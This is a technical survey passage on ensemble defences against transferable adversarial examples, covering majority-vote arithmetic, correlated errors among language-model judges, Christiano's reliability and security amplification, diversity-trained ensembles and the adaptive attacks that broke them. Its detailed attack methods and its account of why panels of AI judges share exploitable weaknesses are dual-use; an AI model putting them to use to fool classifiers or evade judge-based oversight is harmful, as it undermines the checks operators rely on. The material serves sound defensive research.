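Suppose an attack fools each of $n$ models with probability $p$, independently of the others, and $n$ is odd. The chance that more than half are wrong is

$$P_n(p) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With five models and $p = 0.2$, the terms for three, four and five wrong models are 0.0512, 0.0064 and 0.0003, so the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which holds that a larger jury is more reliable if its members err independently and each is right more than half the time. (The formula treats all wrong answers as one answer. With many classes, wrong votes may split and let the right answer win with only two votes, although Goodfellow and colleagues found that models often give the same wrong answer.)

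Now let 15% of inputs carry a weakness that all five models share, and keep each model's overall rate at 20%. On the remaining 85% of inputs, each model must fail at a rate of $0.05/0.85 = 0.059$. The majority is then wrong with probability

$$0.15 + 0.85 \times P_5(0.059) = 0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.0019 = 0.152$$

| Models voting | Wrong majority, independent failures (%) | Wrong majority, 15% shared weakness (%) |
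|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 15.2 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 15.0 |
| 21 | 0.1 | 15.0 |

Adding models never brings the rate below 15% unless models without the weakness form a majority. An operator who tested the models one at a time would measure 20% for each in both cases.

If an attack fools each model more than half the time and the models fail independently, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single model. Dong and colleagues' three-surrogate momentum attack fooled each held-out model at least roughly 70% of the time. At 70%, five independent models would give a wrong majority 84% of the time.

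The average rate at which an attack fools individual models doesn't determine how often it fools their majority vote. If it fools five models 60% of the time on average, it might fool exactly three of them on every image, making the majority wrong every time. It might instead fool all five on a third of the images and two on the rest, making the majority wrong a third of the time. Tests of transfer usually report a rate for each victim or the mean over victims, so they don't show how often the same examples would fool a vote.

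### Random errors and chosen errors

Models' mistakes overlap even when nobody is attacking them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families as judges, which grade text or other models' answers. Each model answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 28% to 36% of them. All nine were wrong together on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but would have been right 99.99% of the time if their errors had been independent.

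The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The nine votes were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, by the formula given earlier for an attacker's similar surrogates. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

Newer and more accurate models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each model chose the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Their majority vote was correct 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% for three independent judges of the same accuracy.

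The errors of frontier models and small open ones were barely correlated (0.07). Yet a mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three strong models, presumably because the small ones made more mistakes. Hossain and colleagues also found that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable, so an operator can't rely on a low average correlation alone.

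These figures describe ordinary errors on text, so they don't carry over to adversarial images. An attacker also chooses the inputs. If 15% of photographs carry a shared weakness, the attacker needs only one of them, and can look for it by testing candidates on surrogates. Even at the 5.8% rate for independent failures, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once 70% of the time.

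### Votes, averages and alarms

An ensemble's protection depends on how it combines its members' outputs. If it averages logits, the attacker may need to fool only one model. Suppose there are two classes, four models favour the right one by a logit margin of 2, and the fifth favours the wrong one by 10. The average margin is $(4 \times 2 - 10)/5 = -0.4$, so the ensemble is wrong although four of its five members are right. Averaging probabilities limits each model's influence. In the same example, the four models each give the right class a probability of 0.88, the fifth gives it almost 0, and the average is 0.70, so the ensemble is right. One model can still decide the result if the others are unsure.

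*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) describes this weakness of averaged logits and proposes taking the median, or the $k$-th highest score for each class, so that a single extreme score has little effect.

An ensemble that averages its members' logits can be less accurate than its worst member. If three models each fail on a different fifth of inputs, and are extremely confident whenever they fail, their average may be wrong on 60% of inputs, while a majority vote is never wrong. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) points out that drawing one member at random for each input does at least as well as the worst member. It also proves that, with $n$ equally vulnerable models, a random draw can cut the attacker's success rate at most $n$-fold, and can reach that limit only if no single perturbation fools two of them.

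Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, compared voting with summed logits on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers under attacks with a budget of 8/255. The best single model was right 54.9% of the time, the summed logits 51.9% and the vote 57.4%. On images crafted against the sum, two of the models were still right about two-thirds of the time, but the third was right only 48.8% of the time and lowered the sum's accuracy. The vote's lead may be somewhat overstated, because a vote has no gradient for an attacker to follow and is harder to test thoroughly. The lead was also smaller with equally robust models, where the best vote reached 59.2% and the best sum 57.9%.

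*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if more than half the models give the same answer to every version of an input within the perturbation budget, no attack within that budget can change the majority vote. The proof does not assume that the models are independent, and it holds even if the attacker has full access to all of them. However, it covers only inputs for which such a majority exists.

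Majority voting also works well against an attacker who controls some of the voters. In *Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024), a vote among classifiers that were each about 90% accurate stayed around 96% accurate as the number of corrupted members grew, while averaging became much less accurate. But a transferable adversarial example goes to every voter, so the attacker is no longer limited to influencing a minority of them.

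When the models disagree, an operator can also withhold an answer and flag the input as suspicious. The table compares rules for five models, with the same failure rates as before. The last column assumes that each model also misreads 5% of ordinary images, independently of the others.

| Rule | Models the attacker must fool | Wrong answer, independent failures (%) | Wrong answer, 15% shared weakness (%) | Ordinary images flagged (%) |
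|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one model at random | the one drawn | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 3 | 5.8 | 15.2 | 0 |
| Answer only if four agree | 4 | 0.7 | 15.0 | 2.3 |
| Answer only if all agree | 5 | 0.03 | 15.0 | 22.6 |

Requiring more models to agree helps greatly against independent failures but hardly at all against a shared weakness, and it causes many more false alarms. Models whose ordinary mistakes overlap set off fewer false alarms, so a low false-alarm rate may be a sign of shared weaknesses. If a service requires unanimity and flags any disagreement, an attacker who only wants to disrupt it can do so by fooling a single model.

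Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification*, measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a system that flags an image whenever its networks disagree. They found that using different architectures alone provided no security, so they also gave each network its own secret transformation of the image. Their attacker had the training data and could query the system for labels without limit, but did not have the networks' weights.

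| Networks | Attack success (%) | Accuracy lost on ordinary images (points) | Accuracy lost if every image is attacked (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 7 | 36 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | 23 |
| 8 | 7 | 17 | 22 |

Going from four networks to eight halved the attack's success but left the total loss almost unchanged. The last column also assumes that the system is constantly under attack. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, the eight-network system would flag or misread about 170 more of the 999 ordinary images while stopping at most one attack. That may be acceptable if a person can quickly check each flagged image, but not if a vehicle must act on the answer at once.

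Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) later compared nine defences in *Beware the Black-Box*. The eight-network system's rate of handling adversarial images correctly was 66.7 percentage points higher than that of a single undefended network. An ensemble trained to be diverse, which averaged its members' outputs, did slightly worse than the undefended network on the same dataset.

### Reliability amplification and security amplification

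In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguished random failure from failure under attack while considering how to build a trustworthy AI system out of many less trustworthy agents.

Reliability amplification aims to make a system less likely to go wrong by chance. It assumes a pool of agents in which all but a small share $\varepsilon$ behave well on every input. In the simplest version, three agents drawn from the pool each propose an action and then vote on the proposals. Bad agents form a majority with probability $3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon^3$, which is about 0.03% when $\varepsilon$ is 1%.

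Christiano regarded a reduction in the failure rate from $\varepsilon$ to about $\varepsilon^2$ as the best case. Many tasks have several good answers, so two good agents may fail to recognise each other's proposals as good, and a bad agent that is much more capable than the others could sway the vote. He thought the procedure would more likely divide the failure rate by some constant.

Security amplification aims to make it harder to find an input on which the system behaves badly. Christiano's example is a clever argument that persuades an agent to sabotage its own project. Ten copies of that agent would all be persuaded by the same argument, so a vote among them would not help. He proposed breaking each input into pieces, so that no agent sees the whole input and an attack must still work after many agents have processed it. This assumes that agents can solve a task in pieces and that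 they are safe when the pieces are simple enough. He considered the approach plausible, but later added that the specific procedure he had described could not work on its own.

Voting among classifiers is a form of reliability amplification, which depends on agents failing separately and for reasons unrelated to the input. A transferable adversarial example violates both conditions, because the input causes the failure and every model receives it. Voting therefore adds security only to the extent that inputs that fool one model don't fool the others. Christiano's ten copies are the extreme case, because they share every weakness. Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues' secret transformations resemble his proposal in that they change the input each component receives.

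### What partial transfer leaves the defender

The defender's best reply is that models differ and most attacks transfer only partially. If five models share a weakness on 15% of inputs, voting among them still removes about a quarter of the attacker's successes. If they shared a weakness on only 5% of inputs, the attacker's success rate would fall from 20% to 7.9%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that committees have also made language-model judges more resistant to prompt injection, which hides instructions in the text being judged.

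An operator can choose models that are hard to fool together. Suya and colleagues found no surrogate ensemble whose examples transferred well to both ordinary and adversarially trained victim models. If a system answered only when an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one agreed, an attacker would need examples that fool both. But much of the protection would come from the adversarially trained model alone, and its extra mistakes on ordinary images would cause false alarms.

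Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, suggest keeping many almost equally accurate models in reserve and switching to another after detecting an attack on the one in use. Among collections of small decision trees trained on criminal-justice data, the more varied ones were more accurate under attack. They present this as the counterpart to research by Yao and colleagues on how diverse surrogates strengthen attacks. The two findings are compatible because variety protects against a perturbation crafted on one model but helps an attacker who crafts on several. Switching therefore works best against someone who has tuned an attack to the current model, and it requires the operator to notice the attack. Hsu and colleagues also show that disclosing more of the models reveals more about the data they were trained on.

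Making attacks harder has some value even if one eventually succeeds. Fooling more models together tends to require more surrogates, more computation or a more visible perturbation, and failed attempts may alert the operator. If attempts succeeded independently 14% of the time, as in the four-network test, an attacker would fail about six times on average before succeeding. But the operator has to run every model on every input, while the attacker needs computation only for the images they alter and can download surrogates for free. The added difficulty is therefore most useful where the operator can trace failed attempts and block the sender, and least useful where the attacker can rehearse on surrogates and needs to succeed only once.

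## Ensemble defences under attack

A vote among ready-made models gives little protection when one perturbation fools most of them. Researchers have therefore tried to build ensembles whose members are harder to fool at once, by combining different defences, training the members to disagree, or training on adversarial examples made with other models. Some of these ensembles resist transferred examples but fail against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence. Most adaptive attacks also use the defended models' weights, so failing against one does not by itself show that transferred examples would succeed.

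### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full access:

- Feature squeezing runs one classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the three answers differ too much.
- An ensemble of specialists pairs a general digit classifier with others that each handle only some of the digits. Its confidence is low unless all the relevant classifiers agree.
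- The third combination flags an image if any of three independently developed detectors does.

The researchers attacked the specialists by adding up the losses of all the relevant classifiers (loss fusion). To attack the detectors, they built a single classifier with an extra "adversarial" class that scored highest whenever any detector flagged the input, then targeted one of the ordinary classes. The table gives the average $L_2$ length of the perturbations they needed, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

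| Defence | Images | No defence | Strongest component alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists | Digits | 1.38 | not reported | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not reported | 0.18 |

The attacks on feature squeezing and the specialists succeeded on every image. A perturbation of length 0.18 on a CIFAR-10 image is a root mean square change of less than one level out of 255, so nobody would notice it. On the digits, a length of 4.76 is a change of about 43 levels, which is visible, although He et al. call it very small.

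On CIFAR-10, fooling the combined feature-squeezing defence took a shorter perturbation than fooling colour reduction alone. An image that passes the combined check should nearly always fool the colour-reduced branch too, so the figure of 0.95 for colour reduction alone probably reflects a poor search for short perturbations. All such figures are upper limits on the perturbation size an attacker needs.

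He and colleagues attribute the weakness of the combined detectors to transfer. Examples made against either of two detectors fooled the third 92% or 96% of the time, so the third added almost nothing. Examples made against one of those two fooled the other less often, 43% or 51% of the time, but a joint attack still needed very little distortion. The researchers conclude that combining weak defences is not enough to make a strong one. They used about 100 images per defence and did not test any strong components.

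*ATHENA* (2020) takes the opposite view. It trains each member on a differently transformed version of the data and argues that these weak defences complement one another if they are numerous and diverse. Attack strength may explain part of this disagreement. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017), 50 noisy copies of a network were about eight percentage points more accurate than one copy under weak attacks, but less accurate under strong ones. The voting arithmetic predicts this reversal once an attack fools most members.

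### Ensembles trained to disagree

A defender can train an ensemble's models together and reward disagreement, rather than rely on ready-made models to fail on different inputs. Four methods do this by diversifying the models' wrong answers, gradients, fragile features, or both gradients and smoothness.

ADP, from Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, lets all the networks agree on the right class but pushes them to spread their remaining probability over different wrong classes. For each network, take the probabilities of the wrong classes and scale them to a vector of length 1. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix $M$, the ensemble's diversity is

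$$\mathrm{ED} = \det\left(M^\top M\right)$$

For two networks, this diversity equals $1 - \cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their vectors. Suppose both give "dog" a probability of 0.7. If they spread the other 0.3 evenly over the same three wrong classes, the diversity is 0. If one spreads it over car, frog and ship and the other over plane, truck and cat, the diversity is 1.

The training loss is then

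$$\sum_k J_k - \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\bar p) - \beta \log \mathrm{ED}$$

where $J_k$ is network $k$'s cross-entropy loss, $\bar p$ is the average prediction and $\mathcal{H}$ is its entropy. The entropy term stops the networks from putting all their probability on the right class, which would leave nothing to diversify. On CIFAR-10, ADP made each of three ResNet-20s slightly less accurate on ordinary images, but their average slightly more accurate, with an error rate of 6.56% instead of 6.78%.

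Pang and colleagues expected adversarial examples to transfer less between networks that favour different wrong answers, and their tests of transfer between ensemble members supported this. But ADP's diversity measure uses only the networks' outputs on training images, and does not directly control how perturbing an image changes those outputs.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, target the gradients instead. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) is

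$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(S(a,b)\big)$$

where $S(a,b)$ is the cosine similarity between the gradients of members $a$ and $b$. This is a smooth stand-in for the highest similarity of any pair, so lowering it pushes apart the members that are most alike.

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested GAL only against transferred examples. The attacker had five surrogates with the same architecture and training data as the five defended models. With small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255), GAL raised accuracy under a momentum attack from 9.0% to 35.0%. It lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 85.1% to 82.4%. At three times the budget, accuracy under attack was 7.4% without GAL and 7.5% with it.

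DVERGE applies the idea that models share fragile features. It perturbs images so that one member extracts features resembling those of a different image, then trains the other members to give the perturbed images their original labels. Each member thus learns to ignore patterns that mislead another. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about why adversarial examples transfer, DVERGE addresses the cause more directly than ADP does.

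### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

Adversarial examples transfer between ordinary ImageNet models even though the models' gradients are almost perpendicular, so a low GAL score may give little protection. *TRS* explains that two models' gradients can be perpendicular at almost every point while their decision boundaries lie close together, if the gradients change direction quickly.

The argument requires a measure of smoothness. A model is $\beta$-smooth if moving the image by a distance $d$ changes its loss gradient by at most $\beta d$. Suppose an untargeted attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ of $L_2$ length at most $\epsilon$. A second-order expansion then limits how much a model's loss can rise:

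$$\Delta J \le g^\top \delta + \frac{\beta \epsilon^2}{2}$$

where $g$ is the gradient at the original image. To fool two models, the attacker has to raise both losses. Adding the two limits and halving the result gives a limit on the smaller rise. If both gradients have length $B$ and their cosine similarity is $S$,

$$\min(\Delta J_F, \Delta J_G) \le \epsilon B \sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}} + \frac{\beta \epsilon^2}{2}$$

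This simplifies the reasoning behind the upper bound in *TRS*. With $\epsilon = B = 1$, perpendicular gradients reduce the first term from 1 to 0.71. If $\beta = 0.1$, the second term adds only 0.05, so the limit is useful. If $\beta = 10$, it adds 5, and the angle between the gradients hardly matters.

Perpendicular gradients offer limited protection even to perfectly smooth models. If $n$ members have perpendicular gradients of equal length, a step along the sum of the gradients raises each member's loss $1/\sqrt{n}$ times as fast as a step of the same length along that member's own gradient. An attacker with full access therefore needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{3}$ (1.7) times as long to fool three members out of five as to fool one.

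*TRS* also proves a lower bound on transfer of the form $C - k\sqrt{1-S}$, where $C$ and $k$ depend on the two models and $S$ is now the lowest similarity at any input. The bound is too loose to predict real transfer rates. Its constants come from the worst input for each model, so it never rises above zero even for two identical models, where every successful example would transfer.

TRS trains an ensemble with penalties for similarity between its members' gradients and for lack of smoothness. It outperformed six other ensemble methods, including ADP, GAL and DVERGE, under eight white-box attacks. Smoothness usually makes a surrogate more useful to an attacker, but here it helps the defender because the members' gradients differ.

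### What adaptive attacks did to diverse ensembles

ADP initially looked strong against attackers with full access. With a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), an iterated attack from a random starting point left the ensemble 48.4% accurate, compared with 23.4% without ADP. But Pang and colleagues ran that attack for only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget.

Tramèr and others re-examined ADP in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), using Pang and colleagues' code and trained networks. One warning sign was that ADP had looked more robust than adversarial training in one comparison. Tramèr's team strengthened the attack in stages, keeping the perturbation budget at 0.01.

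| Attack on the ADP ensemble | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| Original ten steps | 48 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7 |
| Adding an attack that follows the decision boundary | 5 |
| Repeating that attack on the remaining images | 0 |

Most of the drop in accuracy came from running the attack until it converged. The boundary attack then found adversarial examples for the images that the ensemble still classified correctly. It starts from a heavily perturbed image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. None of these steps exploited a weakness specific to ADP, so its apparent robustness in the first evaluation was mostly due to weak attacks.

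This result applies to an attacker who has the weights. ADP might still help against transferred examples, but Mahmood and colleagues compared nine defences and found no benefit from an ensemble of this kind.

The same researchers broke two other ensembles. One gave each class a binary codeword, trained each member to predict one digit of it, and chose the class with the nearest codeword, so that correct members could make up for a few mistaken ones. Its developers reported 57% accuracy at a perturbation budget of about 8/255 and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure was a clear sign that the evaluation was flawed. A budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same grey square, and no classifier could then exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes.

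The cause was gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without making the model much harder to fool. Here, repeated logarithms and other operations made the calculation numerically unstable. The researchers removed these operations and targeted each wrong class in turn, with five attempts at each, which reduced accuracy at 8/255 to below 5%.

The other ensemble, EMPIR, took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers at different levels of precision. A 100-step attack on the average of the networks' probabilities reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5% at 8/255, even though the average was only a rough substitute for the vote.

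An ensemble trained to disagree can also make a weak attack look stronger than it is, because the members' gradients conflict and an attacker who simply averages them may stall even though a successful perturbation exists. In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu found that tests with leading attacks considerably overestimate the robustness of ensemble defences, and proposed an attack that changes how much weight each member gets. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, agree that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. But they found that improved codeword ensembles were more robust than ordinary ones and that adversarial training helped them further, so a failed implementation does not rule out the general design.

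### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (August 2024) builds an ensemble from a single network. It feeds the network several copies of the image at once, at widths from 32 down to 4 pixels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. It takes predictions from the network's intermediate layers as well as its last. The reasoning is that a perturbation that changes the last layer's prediction from dog to car often leaves earlier layers still predicting dog.

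CrossMax, the rule that combines these predictions, first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, so that a layer cannot dominate by having large scores. It then subtracts from each class the highest score that any layer gives it, so that a class cannot win because of one extreme score. Finally, it takes an intermediate score for each class across the layers.

With a ResNet-152 and no adversarial training, this defence reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 against AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Light adversarial training raised the figures to 78% and 51%, above the best results at the time. Attacks on the model also tended to produce recognisable features of the target class instead of noise, which the developers took as further evidence of robustness.

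*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, November 2024) attributed much of the apparent robustness to masked gradients. The random changes to the input alter the gradient each time, and CrossMax passes it through only a few of the layers' scores. AutoAttack can therefore fail even when the model is not robust.

The researchers' first adaptive attack on the multi-resolution self-ensemble seemed to reduce its accuracy almost to zero, but it contained a mistake. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that each round of the attack measured the budget of 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. After 20 rounds, a pixel value could have moved by 160/255. Fort, one of the defence's two developers, reported the mistake to the researchers in December 2024, and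 they acknowledged it.

With the budget enforced, Zhang and colleagues still reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. They attacked a smaller demonstration version and did not test the largest models or the adversarially trained ones. Fort ran his own properly bounded attack on a stronger version that used all 54 layers of a ResNet-152 and found a preliminary accuracy of just over 20% on CIFAR-100.

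The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. Even Fort's figure is less than half of the original 48% and well below the 42% or 43% that the best adversarially trained models had reached. His figure is also only an upper limit, since a stronger attack could lower it.

Fort argues that some of the remaining successful attacks should not count, because the perturbation also changes what people see. When he showed a lecture audience two attacked images with a short list of possible classes, most chose the same wrong answers as the model, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. Images this small may well be ambiguous at 8/255, but two selected images are weak evidence of how often this happens.

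### Training on other models' examples

A defender can also use surrogate ensembles to make training data. Ordinary adversarial training computes perturbations on the model being trained. If it uses a single-step attack, the model can learn to mask its own gradients, which weakens the perturbations but leaves the model vulnerable to examples from other models. Tramèr and other researchers therefore proposed ensemble adversarial training, which augments the training data with perturbations transferred from other models, as *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) explains. The model being trained cannot influence those models' gradients.

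Kariyappa and Qureshi compared this method with GAL on ensembles of five ResNet-20s. The attacks came from five surrogates of the same architecture, with a perturbation budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10. All figures are the accuracy of the defended ensemble, in per cent.

| Training | Ordinary images | Basic iterated attack | Momentum attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.9 | 8.6 | 10.2 |
| GAL | 84.0 | 67.7 | 50.0 |
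| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9 | 79.6 | 66.5 |
| Both | 84.7 | 79.7 | 74.1 |

Ensemble adversarial training resisted both attacks better than GAL and lowered ordinary accuracy by one percentage point, compared with almost five for GAL. Adding GAL to it brought no real gain against the basic attack but helped against the momentum attack. In these tests, training on suitable examples therefore improved resistance more than training models to disagree.

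The protection weakens as attackers improve their methods. The three adversarially trained ImageNet models that Xiong and colleagues attacked had this kind of training, and SVRE and SMER both fooled them more often than a plain momentum attack did. The perturbations used in training do not cover all those a later ensemble attack can find.

PubDef, which Sitawarin and colleagues introduced in 2023, defends against attackers who rely on public models. It selects a few public models with different kinds of training, uses them to generate adversarial examples, and trains the defended model on these examples. The researchers then attacked the defended model with 11 algorithms and 24 public models, most of which they had not used in training.

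On ImageNet, PubDef was 62% accurate under the strongest of these attacks, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 78%, only two percentage points below that of an undefended model. These results suggest that training against a few well-chosen surrogates can protect a model against attacks from many others, and that it reduces accuracy on ordinary images much less than preparing for an attacker with full access.

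PubDef assumes that the attacker's surrogates are public and the defended weights are secret. This excludes attackers who obtain the weights or use queries to train an imitation of the model. LGV and MBA start from a public model but retrain it, which produces surrogates that the defender has never seen. PubDef's results with unmodified public models do not show how well it would resist attacks from these surrogates.

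### Sharpening images before the attack

Another defence changes the images instead of the models. Liang and Pun (2026), in *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, sharpen each photograph before an attacker gets hold of it:

$$x_r = \mathrm{Clip}_{[0,1]}\left(x + \alpha\,(K * x)\right)$$

Here $K * x$ measures how much each pixel differs from its eight neighbours, and $\alpha$ sets the sharpening strength. Sharpening takes a single pass over the image and requires no surrogate or training.

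The method is based on Liang and Pun's observation that averaging perturbations from ten classifiers tended to produce a perturbation that weakens fine detail. After 1,000 steps, the averaged perturbation's cosine similarity with $K * x$ was about $-0.2$, which is far from chance in so many dimensions. With perturbations from a single classifier, the similarity was close to zero. They concluded that loss of fine detail is part of the weakness that models share, and that adding detail in advance should counteract it.

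Liang and Pun tested ensemble attacks with a budget of 10/255, using two sets of three surrogates, one of convolutional networks and one of transformers. The attacks included equal weighting, AdaEA and the Common Weakness Attack. Sharpening reduced the success rate by an average of 14.7 percentage points, apparently at the strongest setting, $\alpha = 0.25$. A reduction of that size would take an attack from 60% success to about 45%.

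Against single surrogates, the reduction was 12.7 points. Targeted success fell from 10.7% to 4.1%. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by 1.5 points at $\alpha = 0.25$ and by only 0.2 points at $\alpha = 0.10$. Sharpening also helped adversarially trained models, though the success rate fell only from 12.1% to 10.3%.

This defence only works if the defender handles the image first, for example when a service stores photographs that someone might later alter. An attacker who supplies their own image has no reason to sharpen it. Liang and Pun tested only attackers who left the sharpening in place. An adaptive attacker could try to reverse it with a slight blur before making the perturbation. The benefit remained after image compression, but compression is not designed to undo sharpening, so those tests do not show whether the defence would withstand such an attacker.

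### What certified ensembles guarantee

Because earlier defences repeatedly failed under stronger attacks, some researchers have sought defences with provable guarantees. For each image, a certified classifier has a radius within which no perturbation can change its prediction. This guarantee holds even if the attacker has the model's full weights and any number of surrogates.

The certificates of individual models can be used to certify their majority vote. Suppose five models all give the right answer, with certified radii of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For perturbations within 0.3, at least three models must keep that answer, so the majority holds. The vote's certified radius is therefore the median of the five, which is higher than the lowest radius but lower than the best model's own.

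Ensembles can also improve randomised smoothing, the main way to certify large networks. This method adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the underlying classifier gives that answer with probability $p > 0.5$, the smoothed classifier cannot change it for any perturbation with an $L_2$ length below

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

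where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.90$, the radius is 0.32. Averaging several networks' outputs makes the answers vary less under noise. If that raises $p$ to 0.95, the radius grows to 0.41. The defender has to estimate $p$ from samples, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%, and every sample has to pass through every network.

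These radii are small compared with the budgets in most transfer experiments. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation that changes each one by 8/255 has an $L_2$ length of 1.74. A radius of 0.41 covers a change of only about 1.9/255 in every value. On a 224 by 224 colour image, even a radius of 1 covers only 0.7/255, while the usual budget of 16/255 allows a length of up to 24. More noise would increase the radius but also hide detail that the classifier needs.

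A smoothed model may resist transferred examples well beyond its certified radius. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, a smoothed model misclassified 26.2% of images at 16/255 under the basic iterated attack on a ResNet-50 surrogate, and 43.1% under GRA, a stronger attack on the same surrogate. Many of the errors under the basic attack were probably ordinary mistakes, since several weak attacks gave almost the same rate. The certificate does not guarantee any resistance beyond its radius, so a better transfer attack could reduce this resistance without contradicting the proof.
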